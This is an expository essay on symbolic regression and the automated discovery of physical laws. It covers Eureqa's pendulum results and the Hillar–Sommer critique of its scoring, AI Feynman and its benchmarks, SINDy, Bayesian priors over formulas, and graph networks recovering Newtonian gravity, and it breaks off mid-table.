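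When Lenat first applied AM's method to heuristics, changing small pieces of their Lisp code, the results were nearly always useless. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), he and John Seely Brown explained why the method had worked better for mathematics. Lisp grew out of mathematics, so many short Lisp programs correspond to mathematical concepts, and a small change to one often produces another. A typical heuristic, however, was a long piece of code, and a random change usually broke it. Lenat made progress with Eurisko only after he designed a new language in which heuristics consisted of many small parts, so that changing one part tended to produce another sensible heuristic. BACON's products and ratios suit power laws in a similar way, so it could get from a table of D and P to Kepler's third law in only three steps.

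## Schmidt and Lipson's pendulum laws

BACON worked through a small set of formulas, using tables that people had prepared. In *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data* (*Science*, 2009), Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson of Cornell University described a program that searches a far larger set and takes its data from recordings of real moving objects. It returned formulas for the energy of several devices. The hardest was a double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from the end of another and the motion can become chaotic. According to the abstract, the program found these formulas "without any prior knowledge about physics, kinematics, or geometry". Schmidt and Lipson started work on the program, which became known as Eureqa, in 2006, according to *Communications of the ACM*.

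### From infrared markers to four columns

The other devices were a cart held between springs on an air track, a pair of carts joined by springs, and an ordinary pendulum. Cameras tracked infrared markers on each device and recorded their positions in three dimensions. *Supporting Online Material for Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data* (Schmidt and Lipson, 2009) explains how these positions were turned into variables. For the double pendulum, Schmidt and Lipson projected the markers onto the plane in which it swings and calculated the angle of each arm with an arctangent. They deleted the moments when one arm hid the other's markers, smoothed the remaining data and used the result to compute velocities. The search received 1,520 rows of four numbers: the two angles, θ₁ and θ₂, and the two angular velocities, ω₁ and ω₂.

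It could combine these with constants, addition, subtraction, multiplication, sine and cosine, using up to 128 operations. Schmidt and Lipson put the number of possible formulas at roughly 10¹⁰⁸, not counting different values of the constants. The search was evolutionary, like PySR's, with 2,048 formulas spread over 32 processor cores. It returned a Pareto front of about ten formulas, and Schmidt and Lipson picked one by hand, looking for the length at which accuracy jumps and then barely improves. In all their experiments, the formula at the jump was an exact law. Somebody who did not know the law could apply this rule, which is an advantage over the tolerances that BACON's designers chose.

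For the double pendulum, the formula at the jump was

k₁ω₁² + k₂ω₂² + k₃ω₁ω₂cos(θ₁ − θ₂) − k₄cos θ₁ − k₅cos θ₂

with a number for each k. This is the total energy, up to scale. The numbers describe only the one device in the laboratory, so Schmidt and Lipson simulated 100 double pendulums with different masses and arm lengths and fitted the formula to each. They then gave the program the masses and lengths and had it search for a formula for each k, which took under 30 seconds apiece. The only constant that stayed the same for all the pendulums was 19.6, twice the acceleration due to gravity.

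### Why the search needed an unusual score

Ordinary symbolic regression predicts one variable from the others. In a conservation law, some combination of the variables stays constant, so there is no single variable to predict. But infinitely many formulas are constant or nearly constant for reasons unrelated to the physics of pendulums. For example, sin²(x) + cos²(x) is always 1, and 4.56 + 1/(100 + x²) stays close to 4.57 while x is small.

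Schmidt and Lipson's follow-up chapter, *Symbolic Regression of Implicit Equations* (2010), describes their attempts to get round this. When they rewarded formulas for equalling zero at every data point, the search almost immediately returned x − x. They added a step that simplified each formula and rejected it if nothing was left, but the search then found formulas that always equal zero but were too elaborate for that step to reduce, such as (x − 1) − (x² − 2x + 1)/(x − 1). When they also rewarded formulas for differing from zero away from the data, they got formulas like 1/(1 + x²), which come close to zero over most of the data without describing it.

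The score that worked compares rates of change. For example, when a point moving round a circle of radius 5 centred on the origin is at x = 3, y = 4, a small further movement changes x by −4/3 times as much as y. This ratio, Δx/Δy, can be measured. A candidate formula f also implies a ratio. If A is the rate at which f changes when only x changes, and B is the rate when only y changes, then f stays constant only if AΔx + BΔy = 0, so Δx/Δy must equal −B/A.

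- For x² + y², A is 6 and B is 8, so the formula gives −4/3, which is correct.
- For x + y, it gives −1, which is wrong.
- For sin²(x) + cos²(x), A and B are both zero and the formula gives no prediction.
- For 4.56 + 1/(100 + x²), B is zero, so the prediction is 0, which is wrong.

The program scores a formula by averaging log(1 + error) over all the data points and negating the result, so a perfect formula scores zero and all others score less. With this score, the search found the equation of a circle in all 20 trials, each in under a minute. With the direct scores, it failed in all 20 one-hour trials. This comparison amounts to an ablation of the fitness function, and it shows that even the simplest success depended on how formulas were scored.

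Researchers still have to rule out trivial constants. *From Data to Laws* (2026), which tests methods on nine simulated systems, defines the task as finding a function that varies as little as possible along each trajectory. A constant function does not vary at all, so this criterion also has to be combined with other constraints.

### What decided which law came out

Schmidt and Lipson write that one can control "to an extent" which type of law the program finds by choosing its variables. Their results for the ordinary pendulum illustrate this well:

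| Variables supplied | Law found |
|---|---|
| Horizontal and vertical position | Equation of a circle |
| Angle and angular velocity | Energy laws |
| Angle, angular velocity and angular acceleration | Equation of motion, from Newton's second law |

The choice of coordinates matters as well as the number of columns. The algorithm can find the circle only when the data give horizontal and vertical positions. Describing the pendulum by a single angle already assumes that it moves on a circle, so whoever computed the angles for the other two rows used the law in the first row to do it.

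The vocabulary mattered less than one might expect. When Schmidt and Lipson removed sine and cosine, the search described the pendulum's energy as ω² + 9.71θ² − 0.70θ⁴. The exact law is ω² − 19.6 cos θ, and its standard polynomial approximation, leaving out a constant, is ω² + 9.8θ² − 0.82θ⁴. The program still approximated the energy well over the recorded swings, but it did not find the exact law, which holds for all swings.

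The selection of data mattered more. Given only recordings of the double pendulum in chaotic motion, the search settled on conservation of angular momentum, which is roughly true when the arms move so fast that gravity makes little difference. Given only slow swings with the arms moving together, it settled on small-angle approximations. It found the exact energy law when Schmidt and Lipson combined the two kinds of recording. They could have seen the need to combine them without knowing the law, since the search had produced two different laws for the same pendulum. But the program did not choose the mixture.

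The exact law also took a long time to find. On 32 cores, the single cart took about 10 minutes, the pendulum 15 minutes, the pair of carts one to two hours and the double pendulum 30 to 40 hours. Schmidt and Lipson then started the double-pendulum search from pieces of the formulas for the pendulum and the pair of carts. They replaced the old variables with the new ones and randomized the constants. This cut the time to 7 or 8 hours, which they call a reduction of nearly an order of magnitude, though the figures give a factor of about four to six. The value of supplied structure can rarely be measured in hours, as it can here. The program had found the pieces itself, but people decided which earlier systems were relevant and which old variables corresponded to which new ones.

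### A score that every formula passes

The mathematician Christopher Hillar and the theoretical neuroscientist Friedrich Sommer, both working in Berkeley, went through Schmidt and Lipson's paper and its supplement line by line. They make two separate criticisms in *Comment on the Article "Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data"* (2012). The first is that the published score cannot distinguish a law from nonsense.

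It concerns systems with more than two variables, such as the double pendulum. For these, the supplement adjusts the rates A and B, on the grounds that x and y may depend on each other. Write r for the measured ratio Δx/Δy. Then

adjusted rate for y = B + Ar

adjusted rate for x = A + B/r = (B + Ar)/r

The formula's prediction for Δx/Δy is the adjusted rate for y divided by the adjusted rate for x. B + Ar cancels, leaving r. The prediction equals the measurement whatever A and B are, so every candidate formula gets a perfect score wherever the division is possible.

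In the supplement, Schmidt and Lipson put the double pendulum's energy through the calculation, found that it reduced to the measured ratio r = Δθ₁/Δθ₂, and took this as confirmation that the method worked. But θ₁ + 7θ₂, which has no physical meaning, also reduces to r, since its adjusted rates are 7 + r and (7 + r)/r, and their quotient is r. Hillar and Sommer also computed the published score for a range of candidate formulas on Schmidt and Lipson's recording of the cart on springs. The score did not vary between formulas, as expected from the algebra.

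Something other than a flat score must have guided the program's search. With a flat score, the search would have been a random walk through 10¹⁰⁸ formulas, which would not have found the energy of a double pendulum.

### Hamilton, Newton and a choice of sign

Hillar and Sommer think that it probably used the plain rates A and B, as in the two-variable case, and accepted a formula if

B/A ± (rate of change of x)/(rate of change of y) = 0

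for some pair of variables and one choice of sign. Their second criticism is that this condition has mechanics built into it. Let x be the position of an object and take its velocity v as the other variable. Write v′ for its acceleration. With the plus sign, the condition becomes

v′ × ∂f/∂v + v × ∂f/∂x = 0

where ∂f/∂v and ∂f/∂x are the same plain rates as before. Hamilton's equations, a nineteenth-century reformulation of Newton's mechanics, describe motion by means of a function called the Hamiltonian, which in these examples is the total energy. For an object of unit mass, they state that ∂f/∂x = −v′ and ∂f/∂v = v when f is the Hamiltonian. Substituting these makes the left side v′v − vv′, which is zero. The energy therefore passes, as does any function of the energy, such as its square.

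The cart on springs makes a good example. It is a harmonic oscillator, which means that its acceleration is −ω²x, where ω is now a constant that depends on the springs and the mass. Try f = ax² + bv². Then ∂f/∂x = 2ax and ∂f/∂v = 2bv, and the condition is

−ω²x × 2bv + v × 2ax = 2xv(a − ω²b) = 0

This holds throughout the motion only if a = ω²b. The formula is then b(v² + ω²x²), which is 2b times the energy, ½v² + ½ω²x². The score therefore fixes the ratio of the two coefficients but not their scale. On the paper's recording, Hillar and Sommer found that the best values were a = 3 and b = 0.5, so ω² is about 6.

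With the minus sign, the same steps give a = −ω²b and the formula b(v² − ω²x²). This is the Lagrangian, kinetic energy minus potential energy, from which physicists can derive the equations of motion. More generally, if f is ½mv² − V(x), where m is the mass and V the potential energy, the condition with the minus sign reduces to mv′ = −dV/dx. This is Newton's second law, since mv′ is mass times acceleration and −dV/dx is the force.

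Schmidt and Lipson said in the supplement that they changed the signs, or took absolute values, "to vary the types of law equations we search for". If the program ignores signs, it can't distinguish the energy from the Lagrangian. It may have confused the two in one of their pendulum results. When they removed cosine but kept sine, the search returned ω² − 19.5999 sin(θ − 1.57079). They list this as the energy law rewritten with a trigonometric identity, but as printed it equals ω² + 19.6 cos θ, which is twice the Lagrangian.

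Hillar and Sommer's charge is too strong for the plus sign. The expression v′ × ∂f/∂v + v × ∂f/∂x is the rate at which f changes over time, so for a single position and velocity the condition requires only that f stay constant. Writing it down takes no knowledge of Hamiltonian mechanics, and it applies equally to a two-variable system in chemistry or ecology. Methods that start from known equations of motion now impose this condition openly, through what *From Flow-Box Invariants to Global Conservation Laws* (2026) calls the directional derivative of the candidate. The charge is much better supported for the minus sign. The oscillator's Lagrangian is not constant. The shape of the data gives no reason to look for v² − ω²x², and a score that rewards this expression is useful because Newton's second law is true.

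Their reconstruction also has trouble with the double pendulum. The pendulum's kinetic energy contains the product ω₁ω₂, so the terms for one arm do not cancel by themselves. Suppose both arms have unit mass and length and are momentarily in line at an angle θ. For the true energy, the left side of the plus-sign condition is −gω₂ sin θ for the upper arm and +gω₂ sin θ for the lower one, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. These add up to zero, but neither is zero alone, so a score based on only one arm's angle and velocity would penalize the correct law.

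A different reading of the supplement avoids this problem. The proof that the score is flat assumes that the two variables being compared are also the two that depend on each other, as in the supplement's worked example. But the supplement also allows each arm's velocity to depend on its own angle while the two angles are compared. If C₁ and C₂ are the rates at which the upper and lower arms contribute to the change in f, the predicted ratio is r × C₂/C₁, where r is Δθ₁/Δθ₂. It equals −r exactly when C₁ + C₂ = 0, that is, when f is conserved. With one sign reversed, such a score would pick out the energy of a double pendulum and reject θ₁ + 7θ₂. Neither the paper nor the supplement makes clear whether the program worked this way, so the rule behind the paper's best-known result remains uncertain.

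### The claim of no prior knowledge

The claim is false as written, because people supplied something from each of physics, kinematics and geometry. The angles came from geometry. The velocities and accelerations came from kinematics, the description of motion, and they largely determined which law the program could find. The minus sign came from physics, as did the more general idea, stated in the paper's first sentence, that nearly all physical laws rest on quantities that stay the same. It would be accurate to make the weaker claim that nobody gave the program the form of the energy law or told it that kinetic energy is proportional to the square of velocity.

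Most of this structure is generic. Angles, velocities and the idea of conservation help with many mechanical systems, so supplying them reveals much less of the answer than putting the term ω₁ω₂cos(θ₁ − θ₂) in the vocabulary would have. The minus sign is more specific, since it works for Lagrangians of one simple form. Hillar and Sommer say the double pendulum's Lagrangian does not have that form, and suggest that this is why Schmidt and Lipson found its Hamiltonian but not its Lagrangian.

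Hillar and Sommer submitted a technical comment to *Science*, which eventually rejected it, and their criticism appeared on the preprint server arXiv in 2012. A four-page version, Hillar and Sommer (2009), *On the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"*, had circulated since the year Schmidt and Lipson's paper was published. Its entry in a bibliography of genetic programming refers readers to a rebuttal that Schmidt wrote in 2009.

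After the criticism, Schmidt and Lipson (2010), in *Entry for the 2010 "Humies" Awards for Human-Competitive Results*, again claimed discovery without prior knowledge of physics, geometry or kinematics. McBride (2017), in *Scientists in silico?*, an essay predicting that AI will eventually do most science, quoted the claim from the original abstract and did not mention the criticism. The follow-up chapter of 2010 was more restrained. It printed only the two-variable score, used simulated data for its mechanical systems and made no claim about Lagrangians.

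The physicists Philip Anderson and Elihu Abrahams raised a different objection in a letter to *Science*, writing that they saw "no mechanism" by which such machines could bring about a scientific revolution, in which a field replaces its basic concepts. The pendulum experiments give no evidence against this view, because the columns of data given to the program already contained the concepts. Lipson himself told *Communications of the ACM* that an expert has to look at the program's equations and "decide whether they're actually useful".

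### Stating the physics openly

Later researchers stated plainly what structure they had built in. *Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2019) cites Schmidt and Lipson as an inspiration, replaces their "hand-picked functions" with a neural network, and makes the Hamiltonian an explicit part of the design.

Hills, Grütter and Hudson (2015), three physicists at Imperial College London, went furthest in crediting the physics. In *An algorithm for discovering Lagrangians automatically from data*, they attribute the power of their method to the broad applicability of the principle of least action, not to the ingenuity of the program. They claim success without any "other" prior knowledge because they had built in this principle. According to the principle, adding up the correct Lagrangian along the path a system actually takes gives a smaller total than along neighbouring paths. Their score tests whether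 a candidate Lagrangian has this property on the recorded motion.

Some expressions, such as a power of x times its velocity, are trivial answers because they satisfy the test on every path. Hills and colleagues also excluded these by adding an invented path, steady motion at a speed of 0.1, on which the right Lagrangian should fail the test.

Their program needed less than five seconds on a laptop to find the exact Lagrangian of a Duffing oscillator, a textbook system with a nonlinear spring, when it searched only polynomials. For a pendulum recorded at a single size of swing, it found a polynomial that predicted that swing well but larger or smaller ones badly. To get the textbook formula with its cosine, they had to allow a wider range of expressions, bias the search towards those that looked like simple Lagrangians and let it run for many hours. With that wider range, they got no result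 for the double pendulum. All their data were simulated. Schmidt and Lipson's program had found the exact form of a real double pendulum's energy from noisy recordings, and that result stands despite the criticism of how they described and explained their score.

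## AI Feynman and the search for textbook equations

By the late 2010s, Schmidt and Lipson's Eureqa was on sale as commercial software. Udrescu and Tegmark (2019), in *AI Feynman*, considered it the best publicly available tool for symbolic regression by far, and set out to beat it with what physicists know about their own formulas. They listed six properties that formulas in physics often have:

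- The variables have known units.
- The formula, or part of it, is a polynomial of low degree.
- It combines a few elementary functions, each of which takes one or two inputs.
- It is smooth.
- It has symmetries. For example, it may depend on two positions only through the difference between them.
- It separates into two parts, added or multiplied together, that share no variables.

AI Feynman tries to exploit these properties one after another. Each time it succeeds, it reduces the problem to a smaller one and starts again. Its designers stated the structure they supplied more plainly than most others in this field.

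### Newton's law of gravity, step by step

One of their test problems was the gravitational force between two bodies:

F = Gm₁m₂ / [(x₂ − x₁)² + (y₂ − y₁)² + (z₂ − z₁)²]

The program receives a table with one column for F and nine for the gravitational constant G, the two masses and the six coordinates, and it has to find the formula for F.

1. Units. Both sides of an equation must have the same units, so the program combines the variables into ratios that have none. It uses the mass ratio a = m₂/m₁ and divides the other five coordinates by x₁, which gives b = x₂/x₁, c = y₂/x₁, d = y₁/x₁, e = z₂/x₁ and f = z₁/x₁. It also divides F by Gm₁²/x₁², which has the units of a force. Nine variables have become six, and the unknown function is now a / [(b − 1)² + (c − d)² + (e − f)²].
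2. Symmetry. The program checks whether the output stays the same when c and d both increase by the same amount. The table almost never contains two rows that differ in just this way, so the program trains a neural network on the data and uses its predictions to fill the gaps. The output does stay the same, so the program replaces c and d with their difference, g. It does the same for e and f, with difference h. Four variables remain.
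3. Separability. If a function is a product p(x)q(y), then its value at (x, y) equals its value at (x, k) times its value at (j, y), divided by its value at (j, k), for any constants j and k that avoid dividing by zero. The program runs this test on the network and finds that a splits off from b, g and h.
4. Polynomials. The part that depends on a is just a. The other part, turned upside down, is b² − 2b + 1 + g² + h². The program fits polynomials up to the fourth degree by solving linear equations, so it finds this one quickly.

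Many other problems end with a piece that is not a polynomial. The program then writes formulas as strings of symbols and tries every string, from shortest to longest. It uses three sets of symbols in turn, because a large set produces too many strings and a small set can make the right string too long.

The first step fixes the inverse square before the program uses any measurements. G has units of m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻², and no other input has units that include seconds. A formula for force, in kg m s⁻², must therefore contain G exactly once, and the remaining units require two powers of mass in the numerator and two powers of distance in the denominator. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance, the constant would have units of m⁴ kg⁻¹ s⁻² instead, so whoever wrote down the units of G already knew the exponent. Nemenman (2020), in *AI theorist?*, a commentary on the program, points out that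 Newton did not know these units and had to introduce the constant himself.

The test problems also included Kepler's third law, in the form T = 2πd^(3/2) / √(G(m₁ + m₂)), where d is the average distance. BACON needed three steps to reach the power 3/2, but here it follows from the units of G, and the program only has to find how the period depends on the ratio of the masses. For about a quarter of the 100 main test equations, Udrescu and Tegmark list dimensional analysis as the only method used, which left only a number to be found.

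Researchers still supply this kind of help. Xia and Zhang (2026), in *Data-driven Progressive Discovery of Physical Laws*, report that their program retraced the path from Kepler's third law to Newton's law of gravity. They gave it the masses, distances and periods of planets and double stars, and the force, which they had computed with Newton's second law. For the Solar System, the program found F = m(4π²/T²)R, where R is the distance. This is Newton's second law for a circular orbit, so the program seems to have recovered the formula they had used to compute the force. Substituting Kepler's third law into this formula gives the law of gravity.

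### The scores, then and now

To compare AI Feynman with Eureqa, Udrescu and Tegmark took 100 equations from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics* and 20 harder ones from more advanced books. For each equation they drew 100,000 sets of input values, usually between 1 and 5, and computed the output. They also tried a set of rather arbitrary formulas from an earlier publication.

| Test set | AI Feynman | Eureqa |
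|---|---|---|
| 100 Feynman equations | 100% | 71% |
| 20 harder physics equations | 90% | 15% |
| Arbitrary formulas | 66.7% | 48.9% |

The perfect score on the 100 equations is weaker evidence than the 90 per cent on the 20 harder ones, because Udrescu and Tegmark improved the program and tuned its settings on the 100, which they say should be viewed as a training set. They selected the 20 only after fixing the settings. The lower score in the last row suggests how much the program depended on its assumptions about physics. Udrescu and Tegmark attribute that score to the formulas' lack of symmetry and separability.

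In an ablation without dimensional analysis, AI Feynman still solved 93 of the 100 equations, including the law of gravity, for which it used the neural network six times. The program could therefore find the inverse square from the data as well as from the units of G. Single ablations are hard to interpret when one component can compensate for another in this way.

One of the two failures on the harder set shows how much can depend on notation. After dimensional analysis, the remaining formula contained a factor of 4π and a squared bracket. The program had no symbol for squaring and needed seven symbols to write 4π, so the brute-force search would have taken about 100 times the age of the universe. Udrescu and Tegmark note that different electrical units would have removed the 4π, and that adding a squaring symbol as well would have made the search quick.

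The Feynman equations became the core of SRBench, a 2021 collection that the field has broadly adopted as its standard, according to *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025). But once the formulas were public, designers could tune their programs to them, and the formulas could appear in language models' training data. *ERBench* (Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps 1,000 formulas secret and releases only data computed from them. With default settings, PySR recovered 29 per cent of these formulas and gplearn, another evolutionary program, recovered 5 per cent. DSR, Operon and a pre-trained transformer recovered practically none.

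These figures can't be compared directly with AI Feynman's 100 per cent, because Kahlmeyer and colleagues did not test that program and their secret formulas came from a generator. They did test PySR on the Feynman equations, and it recovered nearly all of those with one to three operations but almost none with more than 13. They conclude that the length of the formula limits PySR more than moderate noise or a shortage of data does.

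### What the benchmark supplied

Clean data helped AI Feynman, as short formulas did. It could solve almost half of the 100 equations with noise of 1 per cent, but for the law of gravity it needed about a million data points and noise of no more than one part in 100,000. Nemenman observes that few experiments reach even one part in 10,000. *AI Feynman 2.0* (Udrescu, Tan and colleagues, 2020) describes a later version that typically tolerates noise orders of magnitude greater.

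Nemenman admires the search for symmetries, which he calls "the real golden nugget" of the method. His larger worry is whether the method works outside physics. Physicists know which symmetries to expect in a physics textbook, but nobody knows what should replace them for data from living things, which may follow simple rules without being symmetric or polynomial. The program's six assumptions are generic within physics but may be of little use elsewhere.

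Matsubara, Chiba and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Symbolic Regression Datasets and Benchmarks for Scientific Discovery*, examined each equation in the Feynman data. The speed of light was treated as a variable, with values between 1 and 5. The equations for friction (a coefficient times a force) and electric force (a charge times a field) were the same problem, since both multiplied two columns of numbers from the same range. About a quarter of the problems had at least one such duplicate. Every table contained only the variables that appear in the answer.

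They rebuilt 120 of the data sets, keeping physical constants fixed and varying the other quantities over the ranges a typical experiment would cover. They also made a copy of each data set and added one to three columns of random numbers to the copy. The table shows how many of the 120 laws each of three programs recovered, calculated from the published percentages. The AI Feynman version tested was the later, more robust one.

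| Program | Realistic values | Realistic values and irrelevant columns |
|---|---|---|
| AI Feynman 2.0 | 11 | 0 |
| DSR | 19 | 4 |
| PySR | 32 | 8 |

The drop from AI Feynman's original score to 11 out of 120 has several possible causes, because the program version, time limits and data all changed. The two columns differ mainly in the added variables, so the gap between their scores is easier to explain. People therefore do a large part of these programs' work when they leave irrelevant quantities out of a table.

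The added columns were unusual, though, because their typical size could be anything from 10⁻³² to 10³². A scientist would probably notice a column like that. The columns were also too easy to rule out, because random numbers have no connection with the other variables. In a real experiment, an irrelevant quantity often rises and falls with a relevant one.

Measuring only accuracy would have hidden the problem. With the irrelevant columns included, DSR fitted 52 of the 120 data sets almost perfectly but recovered only four laws. Nearly half of these 52 formulas used at least one column of random numbers.

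### Mars and the Moon

Khoo, Yang and colleagues (2023) at the National University of Singapore tested AI Feynman on astronomical data, where choosing the variables is most of the problem. In *Celestial Machine Learning*, they began with Kepler's first law, that a planet's orbit is an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. If r is the distance of Mars from the Sun and θ is its angle round the orbit, the law is r = A / (1 + ε cos θ), where A is a constant and ε measures how elongated the ellipse is. They took r and θ from the Rudolphine tables, which Kepler published in 1627, and varied two kinds of help they gave the program.

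| Input | All functions allowed | No exponentials or logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| The angle θ | No ellipse | No ellipse |
| The sine and cosine of θ | Ellipse | Ellipse |

The program's vocabulary included the cosine in all four runs, but it found the ellipse only when someone had already computed cos θ for it. When it received θ instead, it returned formulas such as r = 0.02θ³ − 0.09θ² − 0.01θ + 1.67. Removing exponentials and logarithms made the list of candidates tidier but did not affect whether the ellipse was on it. The experiment tried every combination of the two kinds of help, so it avoids the weakness of removing them one at a time.

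Kepler calculated the tables from the ellipse he had announced in 1609. They therefore assume much more than Khoo and colleagues state, which is only that the Sun is at the centre and that the orbit lies in a plane. The entries come at exact one-degree steps of an auxiliary angle E, and for an ellipse of Kepler's dimensions the distance is 1.5235 + 0.14115 cos E, in units of the Earth's distance from the Sun. At 61, 91 and 92 degrees this formula gives 1.59193, 1.52104 and 1.51857, which match the printed values to the last digit. AI Feynman was recovering the formula behind a calculated table, much as it did with the textbook equations.

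In a second paper, *Celestial Machine Learning* (2023), Khoo, Rajiv and colleagues started from the positions of Mars and the Sun as seen from Earth in 1601 and 1602. The data came from a NASA database and included the apparent width of each body, which the researchers converted into a distance using the body's known diameter. Kepler, who worked on Mars before the telescope, did not have these widths.

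They converted the positions into three frames of reference, centred on the Earth, the Sun and Mars, and ran AI Feynman on each to find a formula for the distance from Mars to the Sun. They then pooled the formulas and kept the Pareto front. With ordinary x, y and z coordinates, seven of the nine surviving formulas were Sun-centred. The researchers took this as a discovery that the Sun is the right centre, but they had already singled out the Sun by choosing that distance as the target.

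The researchers consider one of the surviving formulas, r = √(x² + 1.178y²), similar in form to the equation of an ellipse. It is also very nearly Pythagoras's theorem for a plane tilted at about 23 degrees to the coordinate axes, which is roughly the tilt of the planets' orbits relative to the Earth's equator. The theorem would hold for a path of any shape in that plane. In angular coordinates, the formula with by far the best fit was a constant divided by an apparent width. This was the researchers' own conversion from width to distance, including the value of the constant.

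They similarly found that most of the best formulas needed only one or two directions in space for each body, and concluded that the orbit is flat. For the final run, they themselves converted the data to Sun-centred positions in a plane. The program had compared frames and projections, but people chose the list of frames and the target, and interpreted the results.

The Moon is harder, because the Sun's pull disturbs its orbit considerably. In *Rediscovering the Lunar Equation of the Centre with AI Feynman*, Shah, Khoo and colleagues (2025) looked for the rule for how far the Moon runs ahead of or behind a body orbiting at constant speed. If M is the angle the steady body has covered since the Moon's closest approach to the Earth, and e is the eccentricity of the orbit (zero for a circle), the difference is roughly 2e sin M, plus smaller terms in sin 2M, sin 3M and so on.

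AI Feynman did not find the rule from M, even when the researchers steered the search towards trigonometric functions. Two of its answers were −0.4M and −arctan(0.2M). When given columns for sin M, sin 2M and sin 3M, it returned 0.1095 sin M, which implies an eccentricity of 0.0548, close to the accepted 0.0549, but lacks the smaller terms. The researchers had also projected the orbit onto a plane, cut the year into separate orbits and used Kepler's first two laws to calculate the Moon's true angle, so the target column already depended on the orbit being an ellipse. They list "reliance on expert-driven coordinate system selection" as a key limitation and propose an extension that would try several frames automatically.

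### Choosing from a library of terms

Coordinates matter just as much to SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics), a different kind of program that Steven Brunton, Joshua Proctor and Nathan Kutz introduced in 2016. It looks for equations that describe how a system changes over time. The user records the variables, estimates their rates of change and draws up a library of candidate terms. SINDy then writes each rate of change as a weighted sum of these terms and pushes as many weights as possible to zero.

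The Lorenz system, a simplified model of convection whose solutions are chaotic, is a standard success. It has three variables:

x′ = σ(y − x)

y′ = x(ρ − z) − y

z′ = xy − βz

Here x′, y′ and z′ are the rates of change, and σ, ρ and β are constants. A library of all products of up to two variables has ten terms, including a constant, so there are 30 weights to find for the three equations. Only seven are nonzero, which is the sparse pattern SINDy searches for.

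Suppose the instrument had recorded w, the logarithm of z, instead of z. The second equation would then contain x times eʷ, which is not in the library, and no choice of weights would give the exact law. Adding exponentials to the library would solve this, but the user would have to think of it. Shah and colleagues name the choice of coordinates and of library as SINDy's remaining difficulties. However, the method replaces an enormous search with a quick calculation, and anyone can see what the user supplied by reading the library.

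### Writing the preference down

Preferences among formulas are often harder to see than a library because they tend to be built into the scoring rule. AI Feynman's brute-force search, for example, penalizes each formula by log₂N plus a term for its error, where N is the formula's place in the list of strings tried. Bartlett and colleagues show that scoring a formula by the length of its description, as this rule does, implicitly imposes a prior. A penalty of log₂N amounts to a prior weight proportional to 1/N, so the thousandth string has ten times the prior probability of the ten-thousandth.

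Bartlett and colleagues prefer to state the prior openly, as in their model of known scientific equations. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2025), in *Bayesian symbolic regression*, defend the general approach, using a simpler prior based on operation counts. They concede that this choice is in a sense arbitrary, but others can see it and object to it.

Because probability theory combines the prior and the fit to the data in a single number, nobody has to pick a formula from a Pareto front by eye, as people otherwise do. In one test, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo generated points from a straight line with heavy noise. Their program returned the line or a simpler formula, while PySR with default settings badly overfitted the noise.

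A stated prior also lets us calculate how much evidence would overturn it. Suppose the prior makes a familiar formula 100 times as probable as an unfamiliar one, and each new measurement favours the unfamiliar one by a factor of 1.1. After 49 measurements the unfamiliar formula is ahead, because 1.1⁴⁹ is just over 100. With enough data, the prior stops mattering for any formula with a nonzero prior weight. Formulas outside a program's hypothesis space have zero weight, so no amount of data can make them win.

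A prior over formulas leaves some assumptions unstated, because each formula also contains adjustable constants that need their own priors. If a user lets a constant range from −1,000 to 1,000 instead of −10 to 10, the same prior probability is spread over a range 100 times as wide. The formula's score falls accordingly, and it falls further for formulas with more constants. Bartlett and colleagues point out that such limits could change the ranking in Guimerà and Sales-Pardo's earlier work, although the usual approximation ignores these limits. To address this, Bartlett and colleagues use part of the information in the data to set the prior on the constants and the rest to compare the formulas.

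Researchers can ablate an explicit prior like any other component. If a program trained on known equations returns a law that resembles one of them, a sceptic can remove the similar equations from the training set, recalculate the prior and rerun the search on the same data.

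## A neural network that recovers Newton's law of gravity

AI Feynman and PySR work on tables with a modest number of columns. A solar system does not fit easily into such a table, because each body's acceleration depends on the masses and positions of all the others. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) applied Eureqa directly to the data for all six bodies in a simulation where the bodies attract one another with an inverse-square force. Its formula for the second body's acceleration contained coordinates of three other bodies but no masses, and it fitted the data poorly.

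Their own method first trains a neural network made of separate parts, each with few inputs, and then uses symbolic regression to find a formula for each part. This makes the search much smaller. If each of two parts has a billion candidate formulas, a joint search covers 10¹⁸ combinations, but separate searches cover only two billion formulas.

### The form of a graph network

The network they chose is a graph network. A graph here is a set of points, called nodes, joined by lines, called edges. For planets, each node is a body and each edge is a possible interaction between two bodies. The network computes accelerations as follows:

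1. For each pair of bodies, an edge function takes the properties of both and returns a list of numbers, called a message.
2. The network adds up the messages that arrive at each body.
3. A node function takes this total and the body's own properties, and returns the body's acceleration.

The edge function g and the node function f are ordinary neural networks, and training adjusts both until the predicted accelerations match the data. If xᵢ stands for the properties of body i, the whole calculation is

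accelerationᵢ = f(xᵢ, Σⱼ g(xᵢ, xⱼ))

Newtonian mechanics has the same form. Each body exerts a force on every other body, and the sum of the forces on a body, divided by its mass, is its acceleration. Symbolic regression then replaces f and g with formulas but leaves the rest unchanged, so every equation the method recovers has this structure, whatever the data.

### Making the messages into forces

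A network of this form can predict well even if its messages don't represent forces. If messages are long, the edge function can pass on each sender's mass and position, leaving the node function to compute their effect on the receiver. *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (Cranmer, Xu and colleagues, 2019) found signs of this in networks trained on systems of four or six bodies and then tested with more bodies. Errors grew sharply in networks with long messages, but less in those whose messages had only two or three numbers.

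There is a mathematical reason to keep messages short. Suppose the network's predictions are exact for any number of bodies, and ignore mass for simplicity. With one neighbour, the force is f(message₁). With two neighbours, the forces add up and so do the messages, so

f(message₁) + f(message₂) = f(message₁ + message₂)

So f is linear. If a message also has as many components as a force, f can normally be reversed, and the messages must be the true forces, apart from a rotation or stretching of the axes. With a hundred components, many different messages give the same force, so f cannot be reversed and the argument fails.

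In 2020 Cranmer and colleagues ran what amounts to an ablation, comparing four ways of handling the messages. They simulated four kinds of force (1/r, 1/r², electric and spring) in two and three dimensions, then used PySR with fixed settings to look for the law in each trained network.

| Treatment of the messages | Laws recovered, out of 8 |
|---|---|
| 100 numbers, no restriction | 0 |
| 100 numbers, penalty for differing from standard random noise | 4 |
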